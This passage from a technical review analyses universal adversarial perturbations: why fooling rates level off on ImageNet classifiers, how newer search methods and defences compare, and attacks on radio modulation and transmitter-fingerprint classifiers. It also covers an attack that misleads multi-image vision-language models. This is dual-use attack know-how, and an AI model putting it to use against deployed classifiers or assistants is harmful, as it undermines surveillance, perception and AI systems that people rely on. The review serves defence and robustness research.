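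The best evidence about the remaining images comes from the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues. They computed five perturbations for VGG16 in separate runs. Each left between 1,282 and 1,438 of 50,000 photographs with their old label, and any two left at least 1,028 of the same photographs unchanged in label. If the failures were independent, two perturbations would have fewer than 40 of these photographs in common. The overlap was also large between networks. GoogLeNet gave 4,745 photographs the same label as before and ResNet152 gave 4,890, when each was tested with its own perturbation. The two groups shared 2,749 photographs, about six times as many as expected by chance.

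If VGG16 gives each of its 1,000 labels about equally often, only about 50 of the roughly 1,300 resistant photographs can be resistant because they already had the dominant label. In a preliminary check, Zhang and colleagues found that resistant photographs tended to have more edges and contrast, such as repetitive patterns. Such strong texture could well compete with the texture of a perturbation, which fits the feature account. It could also change how the network responds to the perturbation, in which case $g$ would be small rather than $D$ being large.

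There is some indirect evidence that the lead matters. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023) reports that weak universal perturbations change the network's predictions for inputs that an attacker has already perturbed individually, but not for clean inputs. Individually perturbed inputs often lie only just across a boundary, so their new label has a small lead. But these inputs are artificial, and the result doesn't show that natural images on a plateau have unusually large leads.

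A comparison of fooled and unfooled images is missing. The layer-by-layer averages in the 2021 study come from 100 random images. At a fooling rate of 97.4 percent, only two or three of these would have kept their label, so the averages describe almost only fooled images. Zhang and colleagues also used a single perturbation strength. Testing the prediction would require measuring $D$ and $g$ for each unfooled image at increasing strengths. If $g$ kept growing on these images, the plateau would be temporary. If it stopped growing while other images continued to respond, the dominant-direction explanation would have its first direct support.

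### Features for the network, but poor examples of the class

Zhang and colleagues call anything the network responds to a feature, whether or not it helps to recognise real objects. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this distinction in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using perturbations aimed at a chosen label on a ten-class version of ImageNet.

Park and colleagues' universal perturbations look more meaningful to people than per-input ones do. A magnified perturbation for "bird" contains shapes like birds' heads, and the patches in which people can best recognise the target also fool the network best when used alone. The universal perturbations still worked to some extent after being shifted horizontally or vertically. The success rate of per-input perturbations fell to 10 percent, the chance level, after a shift of more than eight pixels.

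The shifts matter for the dominant-direction explanation because one dominant feature can correspond to many directions in input space. A finely patterned image and a copy shifted by a few pixels can be almost perpendicular as vectors, yet the network may recognise the same bird's head in both. In the original ImageNet experiments, five perturbations for the same network were also nearly perpendicular, but Park and colleagues think it more likely that such perturbations have very similar content.

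To find out how much the perturbations have in common with real members of their target class, they used them to train new networks:

1. Take an image, such as a photograph of a dog, and choose a target label at random, such as "bird".
2. Add a perturbation that makes an existing network answer "bird".
3. Store the perturbed image under the label "bird", so that only the perturbation is a clue to the label.
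4. Train a new network on many such images and test it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

With per-input perturbations, the new network classified 74.5 percent of the ordinary photographs correctly. With universal ones, it classified only 23.2 percent correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. Failed attacks can't explain the difference, because Park and colleagues used only images on which the universal perturbation had succeeded. Using a larger number of different universal perturbations raised accuracy only slightly. When they computed each perturbation for a group of images instead of a single one, accuracy fell to 34.3 percent for groups of 16 and 19.1 percent for groups of 256.

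So a pattern can dominate a network's response to birds without containing much of what distinguishes real birds. This qualifies the claim that universal perturbations are features, but it doesn't contradict the logit correlations, which only concern the network under attack. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks than per-input perturbations did.

Park and colleagues found that, at the norm they used, universal perturbations failed on some images, while per-input perturbations of the same norm succeeded on all of them. The images that resisted were therefore not robust in general. When they scaled up a fixed universal perturbation, its targeted success rate on an ordinary network rose, as the feature account predicts, but the same perturbation had no effect on an adversarially trained network at any scale they tried. Whether a pattern dominates therefore depends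 on the network as well as the pattern.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, found that the universal perturbations that still fool adversarially trained networks are clearly visible and show patterns of the scene the attacker wants the network to predict. If training removes a network's sensitivity to faint patterns, an attacker apparently has to add something closer to real content.

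### Retraining a network to resist domination

If universal perturbations succeed because a few features dominate the network, then teaching it to cope with such dominance should protect it. Democratic Training, the method of Sun and colleagues, attempts this. They treat the activities in a layer as probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_d$, after rescaling them with the softmax function so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy

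$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Entropy is high when activity spreads evenly and low when a few neurons dominate. If four neurons each have an activity of 1, the entropy is 1.39. If one neuron's activity rises to 5, the entropy drops to 0.26.

Universal perturbations lower the entropy in deep layers. Sun and colleagues therefore altered clean images one at a time to lower their entropy in a late layer, and trained the network to label these images correctly. They mixed in unaltered images to preserve the network's accuracy on clean images. The method needs no universal perturbation or knowledge of the attacker's target, and it used at most 5 percent of the original training data.

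Averaged over seven networks, the defence cut the targeted success rate from 79.4 to 2.8 percent and raised accuracy on perturbed images from 12.6 to 69.3 percent. Accuracy on clean images dropped by about two points. The entropy gap between clean and perturbed images shrank from 16.7 to 0.2 percent. The defence also worked against four other methods of computing universal perturbations, including one that changes only a small patch of the image.

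This is better evidence than a correlation because Sun and colleagues intervened on the supposed cause. During retraining, the network saw only images with concentrated activity and no universal perturbations, yet it still became resistant. They also compared this with ordinary adversarial training that used the same number of clean images and search steps. Averaged over six networks, it left targeted success rates of 16.7 percent when the defender knew the target and 45.5 percent when the training was untargeted. Low entropy therefore seems relevant to these attacks.

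This doesn't show that low entropy is the reason they work. TRADES, an adversarial training method that doesn't use entropy, reduced the success rate to 2.2 percent, although it also lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. DensePure, which removes noise from the input before classification, reduced it to 1.0 percent. A defence can block an attack at many points, and low entropy could be a side effect that happens to produce useful training images. Two other defences limit the overall size of a layer's activity and left success rates of 56 and 62 percent. They should have done better if large activity were all that made a perturbation dominant, although they were designed to stop visible patches.

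The results for VGG19 suggest that a perturbation has two separate effects, which are to impose the attacker's label and to keep the network from recognising the image. After retraining, the network gave the attacker's label to only 7.7 percent of perturbed images, but its accuracy on them was 43 percent, compared with about 66 percent on clean images. At least 15 points of that 23-point drop must come from images that received some other wrong label, so the perturbation still kept the network from recognising many images even when it failed to impose the attacker's label.

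The experiment provides limited evidence about the plateau because its main comparison reused perturbations computed for the original networks. If these fail on the retrained networks, an attacker may only need to compute new ones. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on universal perturbations, new ones still fooled it on 76 percent of images. The equivalent test here would be to compute new universal perturbations for the retrained networks at increasing strengths. The results would support the feature account if the successful perturbations again lowered the entropy and produced a dominant label. If they succeeded without doing either, domination would be just one of several ways to fool a network.

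## Better optimisation and a second perturbation: can the plateau be raised?

A better search for a perturbation of the same strength should change the labels of photographs that kept them because the earlier search was weak, but not of those that kept them because of the classifier's geometry. Researchers have been attacking the same few ImageNet networks at the same strength since 2017, so there is enough data to check.

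A search algorithm may fall short of $F^*(\xi)$, the best possible fooling rate under the norm limit $\xi$. If a new algorithm reaches a higher rate than an old one, the old one was below $F^*(\xi)$ by at least the difference. If it doesn't, the old algorithm may be close to $F^*(\xi)$, or both may be well below it.

The ImageNet comparisons use a single perturbation strength, so a higher success rate could mean that the plateau is higher or that the curve reaches the same plateau at a lower strength. In both cases, a universal perturbation can change the labels of the additional photographs.

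### Fooling rates at the same strength since 2017

The two most recent methods in the comparison are stochastic gradient aggregation, from *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), and dynamic maximin optimisation, from *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025). Both studies copied the main conditions of the original experiments: an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10, a sample of 10,000 training images, and a fooling rate measured on the 50,000 validation images.

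The networks match less closely. Later tables list the original rate of 93.3 percent under AlexNet, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured it on CaffeNet, a slightly modified version of AlexNet. Both newer studies also report results for the original algorithm on their own copies of the networks, so the old and new methods can be compared within a single study.

| Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 | Average |
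|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, as published | 93.3% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Original algorithm, 2023 rerun | 86.5% | 74.5% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| Original algorithm, 2025 rerun | 84.3% | 55.0% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 57.4% | 69.4% |
| NAG (2018) | 96.4% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | 96.2% | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% | 92.9% |
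| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | 96.5% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| Gradient aggregation (2023) | 97.4% | 92.1% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| Dynamic maximin (2025) | 97.2% | 93.3% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 92.9% | 95.9% |

The VGG16 results are the clearest. In the 2023 rerun, the original algorithm left 23.3 percent of photographs with their old label, while gradient aggregation left 1.6 percent. At least 93 percent of the photographs that kept their label under the first perturbation therefore changed label under the second, which was no stronger. Immunity to universal perturbations of this size can't explain why the first one failed on those photographs.

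The ranking of the networks also changed. In the published results of the original algorithm, VGG19 was the hardest of the five to fool and VGG16 the second hardest, but by 2025 they were the two easiest. If the height of each network's plateau had reflected its geometry, a better search should not have reversed the order.

The reruns are another reason for caution, because the same algorithm at the same nominal strength fooled ResNet152 on 84, 79 and 57 percent of photographs in three studies. The implementations and settings probably differed, but a fooling rate that varies this much is weak evidence about the network.

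The averages for 2023 and 2025 are nearly identical, at 95.93 and 95.92 percent. Similar agreement has been misleading before, so this may not be the limit set by the classifiers. The original algorithm and NAG work very differently, yet their published rates on VGG16 were 78.3 and 77.6 percent. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues reached 94.3 percent.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Alternating Loss Functions* (Şen, 2022) compares methods for targeted attacks on ImageNet networks at equal $\ell_2$ norms. On a vision transformer, the original algorithm and a later feature-based method both stopped at 50 percent success, while Şen's method reached 95 percent. Şen's method was designed to stay at about 95 percent, so that figure wasn't a limit either. On VGG16, the three methods reached 30, 70 and 95 percent, in the same order.

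### Why gradients from different images cancel

Most newer searches use gradients. For a single image, the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the perturbation would increase the classifier's error fastest. The search combines the gradients from a batch of images, changes the perturbation slightly in the resulting direction, and repeats this with another batch. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel.

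Some of this cancellation comes from the classifier. In the two-class linear example, the gradients of the two classes point in exactly opposite directions, so any step that helps with one class hurts with the other, however the gradients are combined.

Other cancellation is an artefact of the search. Many methods keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so a large entry counts the same as a tiny one. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two successive gradients, four entries of which are shown here.

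| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Signs taken first, then added | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradients added first, then the sign taken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the search takes the signs of the gradients before adding them, entries 1 and 4 don't change, although they contain the largest values. The sign of an entry of −0.01 cancels the sign of one of 1.00. If the search adds the gradients first, the large values remain. The two batches' gradients barely conflicted in these entries, so geometry did not cause the lost progress.

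Larger batches reduce the problem, because they give steadier averages and require fewer rounding steps. But Liu and colleagues found that very large batches lowered the fooling rate again. They attribute this to the search settling on perturbations that fit the sample too closely, which the randomness of small batches helps avoid. Their method keeps small batches but adds up the gradients from many of them before rounding.

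They also tested a version that calculated as many gradients but rounded each one separately. It did much worse, so the improvement didn't come only from more computation.

Dynamic maximin optimisation mainly addresses the risk of overfitting to one sample and one set of weights. During the search, it slightly adjusts both the network and the images to make the images easier to recognise, so the perturbation has to succeed under harder conditions. It also uses the size of the gradient entries, not just their signs. On VGG16, it achieved a fooling rate of 98.4 percent in about 141 minutes, compared with 92.8 percent in 28 minutes for a basic gradient search.

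### A plateau in the number of training images

The fooling rate can also rise quickly and then level off as the search uses more training images, which is easy to confuse with the plateau that appears as strength increases. Liu and colleagues and the dynamic maximin study both found that extra images stopped helping beyond a certain sample size. Both kept the perturbation's strength fixed, so their curves don't show whether a stronger perturbation would have fooled more photographs.

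They also average over five networks, although the search used only one of them. Liu and colleagues' perturbation for VGG16 fooled VGG16 on 98 percent of photographs, but averaged only 68 percent across all five networks. More photographs can do little to offset the differences between networks, so the averaged curve could flatten even if the rate on the attacked network could still rise.

The results for networks attacked with their own perturbations are more informative. These averages come from the rates in the dynamic maximin study:

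| Method | 500 training images | 10,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 27.1% | 69.4% |
| Basic gradient search | 60.4% | 91.7% |
| Gradient aggregation | 77.9% | 95.0% |
| Dynamic maximin | 92.3% | 95.9% |

Going from 500 to 10,000 images raised the original algorithm's success rate by 42 points and dynamic maximin's by fewer than four. Dynamic maximin did better with 500 images than the original algorithm did with 10,000. Those 500 images cover at most half of the 1,000 classes, so a few hundred photographs contain most of the information needed to fool the network on the rest. When an algorithm has a low success rate with a small sample, it is largely because it fails to use that information.

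In *TRM-UAP*, Liu, Feng and colleagues searched without photographs, using only noise and artificial patchworks, and chose perturbations that strongly activate the network's earlier layers. Their average fooling rate on the same five networks was 86.4 percent, higher than the published average for the original algorithm. They reached 94.3 percent on VGG16 but only 67.5 percent on ResNet152, where the original algorithm reached 84.0. Across five runs, the standard deviation was at most 0.35 points on any network. A search can therefore stop at nearly the same rate every time even when a much higher rate is possible.

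The same study adds to the evidence that VGG16 has no fixed dominant label. When the search used the first 80 percent of the layers, the most common label for perturbed photographs was "theater curtain", which the network also gave to the perturbation alone. When the search used the last 20 percent, the most common label was "brass", but the network labeled the perturbation alone "obelisk".

### Which classes and networks resist

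Even if universal perturbations can fool the network on most photographs, some classes could still resist all of them. In a class-wise experiment, Gupta and colleagues found that 77 classes had fooling rates below 20 percent on VGG-16, which seems to support this. They conclude that some classes are inherently harder to misclassify with universal perturbations.

The later results contradict this, at least for VGG16. The dynamic maximin perturbation left 1.57 percent of the 50,000 validation photographs with their old label, or about 785. The 77 resistant classes contain 50 photographs each, or 3,850 in total. Even if all 785 belonged to these classes, the perturbation must have fooled nearly 80 percent of their photographs, assuming both studies used equivalent copies of the network. Gupta and colleagues used the same $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10, so the later perturbation wasn't stronger. It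 also had to work on all 1,000 classes at once, which should have been harder.

Their intermediate results suggest why their rates were so low. They started with a separate perturbation for each image, which fooled VGG-16 on 99.4 percent of images. When they pushed each image towards the average of all other classes instead of the nearest one, the rate was still 96.2 percent. It fell to 46.0 percent when they replaced the network with a linear approximation, which gave them a single perturbation for the whole class. This last step both shared a perturbation across images and ignored the network's nonlinearity. The variation between classes may therefore come mainly from differences in how well the linear approximation fits.

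Sharing a perturbation among images lowers the success rate much more clearly on adversarially trained networks. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, divided the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into equal-sized groups and computed one perturbation per group, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. They compared several ways of dividing the search's effort among the images in a group. Three of these methods gave the following average success rates on an adversarially trained ResNet18.

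| Images per perturbation | Equal effort for all images | Focus on the hardest image | Focus on images not yet fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 50.1% | 48.0% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 33.7% | 39.3% |
| 12 | 27.4% | 20.5% | 35.0% |
| 16 | 25.5% | 15.7% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 24.3% | 14.7% | 30.1% |

Some decline is expected because a perturbation shared by 20 images is also available to each subgroup of four, so the best average rate for the subgroups can't be lower than the best rate for the whole group. The size of the drop is more informative, since 20 images are still very few, yet the best method's rate was about 18 points lower than for groups of four. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the same method's rate fell from 72.7 to 54.1 percent. For most groups, no method found a perturbation that fooled every image.

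The choice of search method still matters on these networks. With 20 images per perturbation, the best method in the table succeeded twice as often as the worst. Focusing on the hardest image worked best for groups of four but worst for groups of 12 or more, presumably because the search concentrated on images whose classification it couldn't change anyway.

But the rates fell for every method, which suggests that the images need different perturbations. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that an adversarially trained digit classifier had no strongly shared directions. The dominant-direction account could be partly right here, since the images seem to have less in common for a single perturbation to exploit. Bui and colleagues tested only one perturbation strength, so their results don't show whether the success rate would level off or keep rising at higher strengths.

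### A second perturbation for models that read several images

If one perturbation fails on some inputs because it exploits a single direction, a second one might succeed on them. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) studied attacks with several universal perturbations on language models that answer questions about a set of images. They computed the perturbations on one model, Mantis-CLIP, and counted an attack as successful if the model's answer was wrong.

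The success rate rose with perturbation strength but gained little above 12/255 of the pixel range. Using two perturbations instead of one clearly raised it at every strength tested. A third or fourth hardly helped.

This fits the single-direction account if the second perturbation supplies a direction that the first one lacked, but the same pattern could appear even if both exploited exactly the same direction, because each perturbation goes on a different image in the set. If the question asks the model to compare two images, the second perturbation corrupts the only clean image left, and there is no image for a third.

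Ishmam and colleagues offer another explanation for why further perturbations add so little. They trained the perturbations to draw the model's attention from the clean images to the altered ones, so that the effect would spread. The full method had a success rate of 73.4 percent on the Mantis-Eval benchmark. Without this part of the training, they report 70.3 percent in one place and 61.1 percent in another, so it isn't clear how much the spreading contributes. Mantis-Eval also has only 217 questions, which gives a rate near 73 percent a margin of error of about six points, so small gains from a third perturbation or from strengths above 12/255 might not show in the curves.

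The success rate may also level off for a simpler reason, similar to the one-label limit. Once the model can no longer use the images, it has to guess, and some guesses are right. Guessing among four equally likely options would be wrong 75 percent of the time. On NLVR2, a benchmark of true-or-false statements about pairs of images, guessing gives an error rate of 50 percent, and the attack's success rate on Mantis-CLIP was 52.7 percent. The success rate also includes questions the model would have answered wrongly without any attack, so part of each curve may not be due to the perturbations.

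An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing the same perturbation applied to two images with a different perturbation applied to each. If the different perturbations succeeded more often, a second direction would be contributing to the gain; otherwise, the gain came from altering more images.

For a classifier with a single input, adding two perturbations to the same image is the same as adding one, because $v_1+v_2$ is itself a single vector. A second perturbation helps only if the attacker chooses between them for each image. In the two-class linear example, a choice between $+aw$ and $-aw$ raises the limit from 50 to 100 percent. On VGG16, the five perturbations from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 study mostly failed on the same photographs, so choosing the better of two for each photograph could have raised the fooling rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. The researchers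 didn't design these perturbations to complement each other, however, and a pair computed jointly might do better.

### How much of the shortfall came from the method

For each network, the table compares the photographs that kept their labels under the original algorithm, as published, with those that kept them under the better of the 2023 and 2025 methods.

| Network | Kept their label, original | Kept their label, best of the two | Reduction |
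|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.7% | 2.6% | 62% |
| GoogLeNet | 21.1% | 6.7% | 68% |
| VGG16 | 21.7% | 1.6% | 93% |
| VGG19 | 22.2% | 2.2% | 90% |
| ResNet152 | 16.0% | 6.0% | 63% |
| Average | 17.5% | 3.8% | 78% |

More than three quarters of the historical shortfall was therefore due to the method. If the 2023 and 2025 reruns are the baseline instead of the published rates, the share is between 80 and 90 percent. These are minimum estimates, since a better method could reduce the shortfall further. FG-UAP, the 2022 method from the previous section, already reached 95.6 percent on ResNet152, which would lower that network's remaining shortfall from 6.0 to 4.4 percent.

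With 1,000 classes, the one-label limit of 99.9 percent explains only about 0.1 points of the remaining gap. The gap is largest on GoogLeNet and ResNet152, where the result also depends most on the search. The original algorithm lost the most on these two networks in the 2025 rerun. In the same study, gradient aggregation with only 500 training images fooled GoogLeNet on 68 percent of photographs and ResNet152 on 43 percent, compared with over 90 percent on the other three networks. It would therefore be premature to attribute the last few percent on these two to geometry.

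Those photographs could also be further from their decision boundaries, so that a stronger perturbation would change their labels. Şen's experiments at higher $\ell_\infty$ norms are some evidence for this. Two of the methods reached a success rate of 100 percent, to the nearest percent, on all five networks tested, including GoogLeNet and VGG16. These norms may not be on the same scale as the limit of 10 in the other studies, and ResNet152 was not tested. But if no universal perturbation, however strong, could change the labels of a sizeable group of photographs, the success rate should have stopped below 100 percent on at least some of these networks.

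## Radio signal classifiers, where strength is measured as transmitted power

Studies of radio classifiers usually plot success rate against power, and the strongest perturbation can have hundreds of times the power of the weakest. One of these studies reports a universal attack whose success rate stops rising at 90 percent. It explicitly attributes this to a "dominant characteristic" of the perturbation, so readers can check its results against that explanation.

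### Modulation classification and decibels

A radio transmitter encodes bits by varying a wave according to a rule called a modulation scheme. For example, BPSK switches the wave between two phases, and QPSK switches it between four. A modulation classifier predicts the scheme from a short window of the received signal. Spectrum monitors and surveillance systems use such classifiers on signals of unknown format.

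Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, introduced two measures of strength for attacks on these classifiers. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares the perturbation's power $P_v$ with the signal's power $P_x$, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares it with the power $P_n$ of the background noise. In decibels (dB),

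$$\text{PSR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_v}{P_x}, \qquad \text{PNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_v}{P_n} = \text{PSR} + \text{SNR},$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the noise has a power of 1, the signal 10 and the perturbation 1. The signal is then 10 dB above the noise, the perturbation is at $-10$ dB relative to the signal, and $-10 + 10 = 0$ dB relative to the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation at or below 0 dB PNR nearly imperceptible, because it is no stronger than the noise the receiver already copes with.

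Power is proportional to the squared $\ell_2$ norm, so every 20 dB multiplies the norm by ten.

| PSR | Perturbation power, as a share of signal power | Perturbation norm, as a share of signal norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 100% | 100% |
| −10 dB | 10% | 32% |
| −20 dB | 1% | 10% |
| −30 dB | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| −40 dB | 0.01% | 1% |

On this scale, the ImageNet perturbations with 4 percent of the average image norm are at about $-28$ dB. A radio attack at $-10$ dB has a norm eight times as large relative to its input. Decibels also compress the high-strength end of a graph, so the part of the CaffeNet curve between norms of 2,000 and 10,000 would span only 14 dB.

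### An attack along the main shared direction

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked VT-CNN2, a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, using a public dataset of 220,000 simulated signals. Each signal is a window of 128 pairs of numbers, labeled with one of 11 modulation schemes and one of 20 noise levels.

They computed the universal perturbation directly from the kind of singular vectors that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used to study boundaries:

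1. For each signal in a small sample, compute the gradient of the classifier's error and scale it to length 1.
2. Put these gradients into a matrix and find its first singular vector $v_1$.
3. Multiply $v_1$ by the permitted norm.

If the sample stays the same, the direction doesn't depend on the permitted norm, so a fixed-direction sweep and a re-optimised sweep give the same curve. The method exploits a single shared direction, the kind described in the dominant-direction explanation. But a singular vector has no preferred sign, and the published algorithm doesn't test whether $v_1$ or $-v_1$ fools more signals. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies a similar method to neural networks that decode error-correcting codes, with gradients averaged over random noise. Its matrix also stays the same if every gradient is reversed.

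At equal power, the shared direction fooled VT-CNN2 more often than a perturbation from the original ImageNet algorithm did. This is good evidence that the signals share a useful direction, and it is another case in which the original algorithm did not reach the best possible rate. Computing the shared direction from 50 signals took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the original algorithm.

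Sadeghi and Larsson report these effects on accuracy:

| Attack | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Per-input | falls to zero when the perturbation is about as strong as the noise, at all three noise levels tested |
| Universal | falls by half at −10 dB PSR |
| Jamming with random noise of the same power | falls much less than under the universal attack |

The per-input curve flattens at zero because accuracy can't go any lower. No level is given at which the universal curve or the jamming curve flattens.

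The one-label limit can't account for the accuracy that remains at $-10$ dB. According to Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, the collection has 1,000 windows per scheme at each noise level, so a network that gave every window the same label would have an accuracy of one in eleven, or 9.1 percent. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021) reports 69 percent accuracy on the same data before the attack, with the signal 10 dB above the noise. The half that remains at $-10$ dB is about 35 percent, and windows of any one scheme can contribute at most 9 of those 35 points. The network must therefore have recognised many windows of other schemes too.

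Those windows were still vulnerable to small perturbations. With the signal 10 dB above the noise, a PSR of $-10$ dB equals a PNR of 0 dB, and per-input attacks of that strength fooled the network every time. Fooling the network on those windows required a different direction, the opposite sign or more power. More power should eventually be enough for most of them, because VT-CNN2 uses ReLU activations. By the earlier derivation for very strong perturbations, its accuracy must approach 9.1 percent unless two labels tie. If the accuracy curve were flat at 35 percent for a while, it would have to fall again later.

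### Later curves for modulation classifiers

Several groups have since plotted the effect of universal attacks against power on the same data and network. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* repeats the attack ten times, using a new perturbation computed from 50 signals each time, and averages the accuracy. At 0 dB PNR, where the perturbation's norm is about 30 percent of the average norm of a received signal, the paper's defence raises accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. The paper doesn't report whether the undefended network's accuracy stops falling at some power.

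Bahramali and colleagues replaced the single perturbation with a generator, a second network that produces a different universal perturbation for every signal. On modulation classification, the generator was no better than a single perturbation when the receiver had no defence, although one might expect many directions to help if a plateau arises because one direction misses some signals.

This is to be expected if both searches work well. The generator doesn't take the signal as input, so its success rate is an average over the perturbations it produces, which can't exceed the rate of the best one. On another task, in which neural networks both encode and decode the message, the generator did increase the error rate. Bahramali and colleagues attribute this increase to easier optimisation, since a search for a single vector can get stuck in a local optimum.

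The generator's main advantage was against a receiver designed to remove the perturbation. Such a receiver can subtract the known content of pilot signals from what it receives, which leaves the perturbation plus noise. Averaging this remainder over many pilots gives an estimate of the perturbation, which the receiver can subtract from later signals. In the modulation experiment, this defense left the network with 67 percent accuracy under a single perturbation, compared with 69 percent without an attack. Accuracy fell to 23 percent under the generator's changing perturbations.

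Subtracting the receiver's estimate of the perturbation could produce a plateau that doesn't depend on the classifier. The error in that estimate comes from noise in the pilots, so it doesn't grow with the perturbation. If timing, phase and channel stay the same, the same small error reaches the classifier whatever power the attacker uses, and the success rate stays flat and low.

### A plateau at 90 percent, attributed to a dominant characteristic

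The explicit attribution comes from a different radio task, recognising individual transmitters by small imperfections in their hardware. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers for this task in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*. They used ten devices that communicate by LoRa, a low-power radio standard for connected sensors. The classifiers were a convolutional network and two kinds of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU, which process a signal step by step.

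They raised the power of universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) from $-40$ to $-15$ dB PSR, and the success rate leveled off at 90 percent. They write that this "can be attributed to the dominant characteristic of the UAP". They cite the original ImageNet paper, the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues that found the "brain coral" label, and the study of dominant labels in speech commands.

They explain in their next sentence that, at high power, the classifier attributes every packet to one device, so packets that really come from that device still count as correct. With ten equally common devices, this one-label limit on the success rate is exactly 90 percent, because success here means that the predicted device isn't the true one. The explanation therefore requires a dominant label, but not a single dominant direction or packets that fail to respond to the perturbation.

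The numbers fit it closely. Ma and colleagues also computed perturbations on one network and used them on others, with two versions of each type of network. The ranges below include each network attacked with its own perturbation:

| Computed on | Used on | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Convolutional | 52.3% | 90% |
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 64.6% | 86.1% |
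| Recurrent | Convolutional | 49.4% | 87.1% |
| Recurrent | Recurrent | 87.2% | 90.1% |

Among the four recurrent networks, 15 of the 16 rates are 90.0 or 90.1 percent. If the plateau depended on how many packets responded to a shared direction, different networks would be very unlikely to agree this closely. The lower rates elsewhere in the table are harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues don't report the perturbation strength for them.

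The attack also needed far more power against the convolutional network than against the LSTM. A perturbation at $-40$ dB fooled the LSTM on about 80 percent of packets, while fooling the convolutional network on 84 percent took about $-16$ dB, which is more than a hundred times the power. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the same limit of 90 percent for both networks.

Per-input attacks on the same classifiers had success rates above 90 percent. At $-30$ dB, one such attack reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6 to 5.2 percent, and the wrong answers were spread over all ten devices. At $-40$ dB, per-input attacks fooled both recurrent networks on nearly 100 percent of packets. So a perturbation of moderate strength can change the label of packets from the dominant device. The universal perturbation doesn't change their label because it pushes these packets towards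 the label they already have.

The success rate may also level off because the search stops once it reaches a target rate, which Ma and colleagues don't state. But a target of 90 percent would apply only to the network used in the search, so it wouldn't explain why a perturbation computed on a GRU also fools an LSTM on 90 percent of packets.

Ma and colleagues didn't test their explanation separately. They show which devices the classifier predicts under per-input attacks but not under universal ones, and they don't identify the dominant device. A targeted universal attack would be a simple check. If one label dominates, the share of packets classified as the target should approach 100 percent at high power, while the untargeted success rate stays at 90 percent.

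Some radio attackers can avoid the one-label limit because they know the true label. In *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the transmitter perturbs its own signal to hide the modulation scheme from an eavesdropper. It can prepare one perturbation for each scheme and use the one that matches, like the per-class perturbations in the pathology and speech experiments.

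Comparing a plateau with the limit for equal classes can mislead if the classes are not equally common. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* classifies radar signals as cars, pedestrians, cyclists or trams, and one of its universal attacks levels off at 90 percent. With four equally common classes, a single dominant label would give only 75 percent. A single label could give 90 percent only if its class made up about a tenth of the test signals. Otherwise the perturbation must have sent different signals to different labels, as on the chest X-rays.

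### Channels, phase and timing

Most of these experiments add the perturbation to the classifier's input on a computer. A transmitted perturbation first passes through the air, where reflections and distance change it. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, model this by multiplying each entry of the perturbation by its own factor:

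$$\delta_{\text{received}} = (h_1\delta_1,\; h_2\delta_2,\; \dots,\; h_p\delta_p).$$

If the channel's factors are all equal and positive, the perturbation only becomes weaker. A loss of 20 dB moves the curve of success against transmitted power 20 dB to the right, and the plateau stays at the same height. Unequal factors also change the perturbation's direction. For example, a channel with factors 1 and $-1$ turns the perturbation $(1, 1)$ into $(1, -1)$, which has the same power but is perpendicular to the original.

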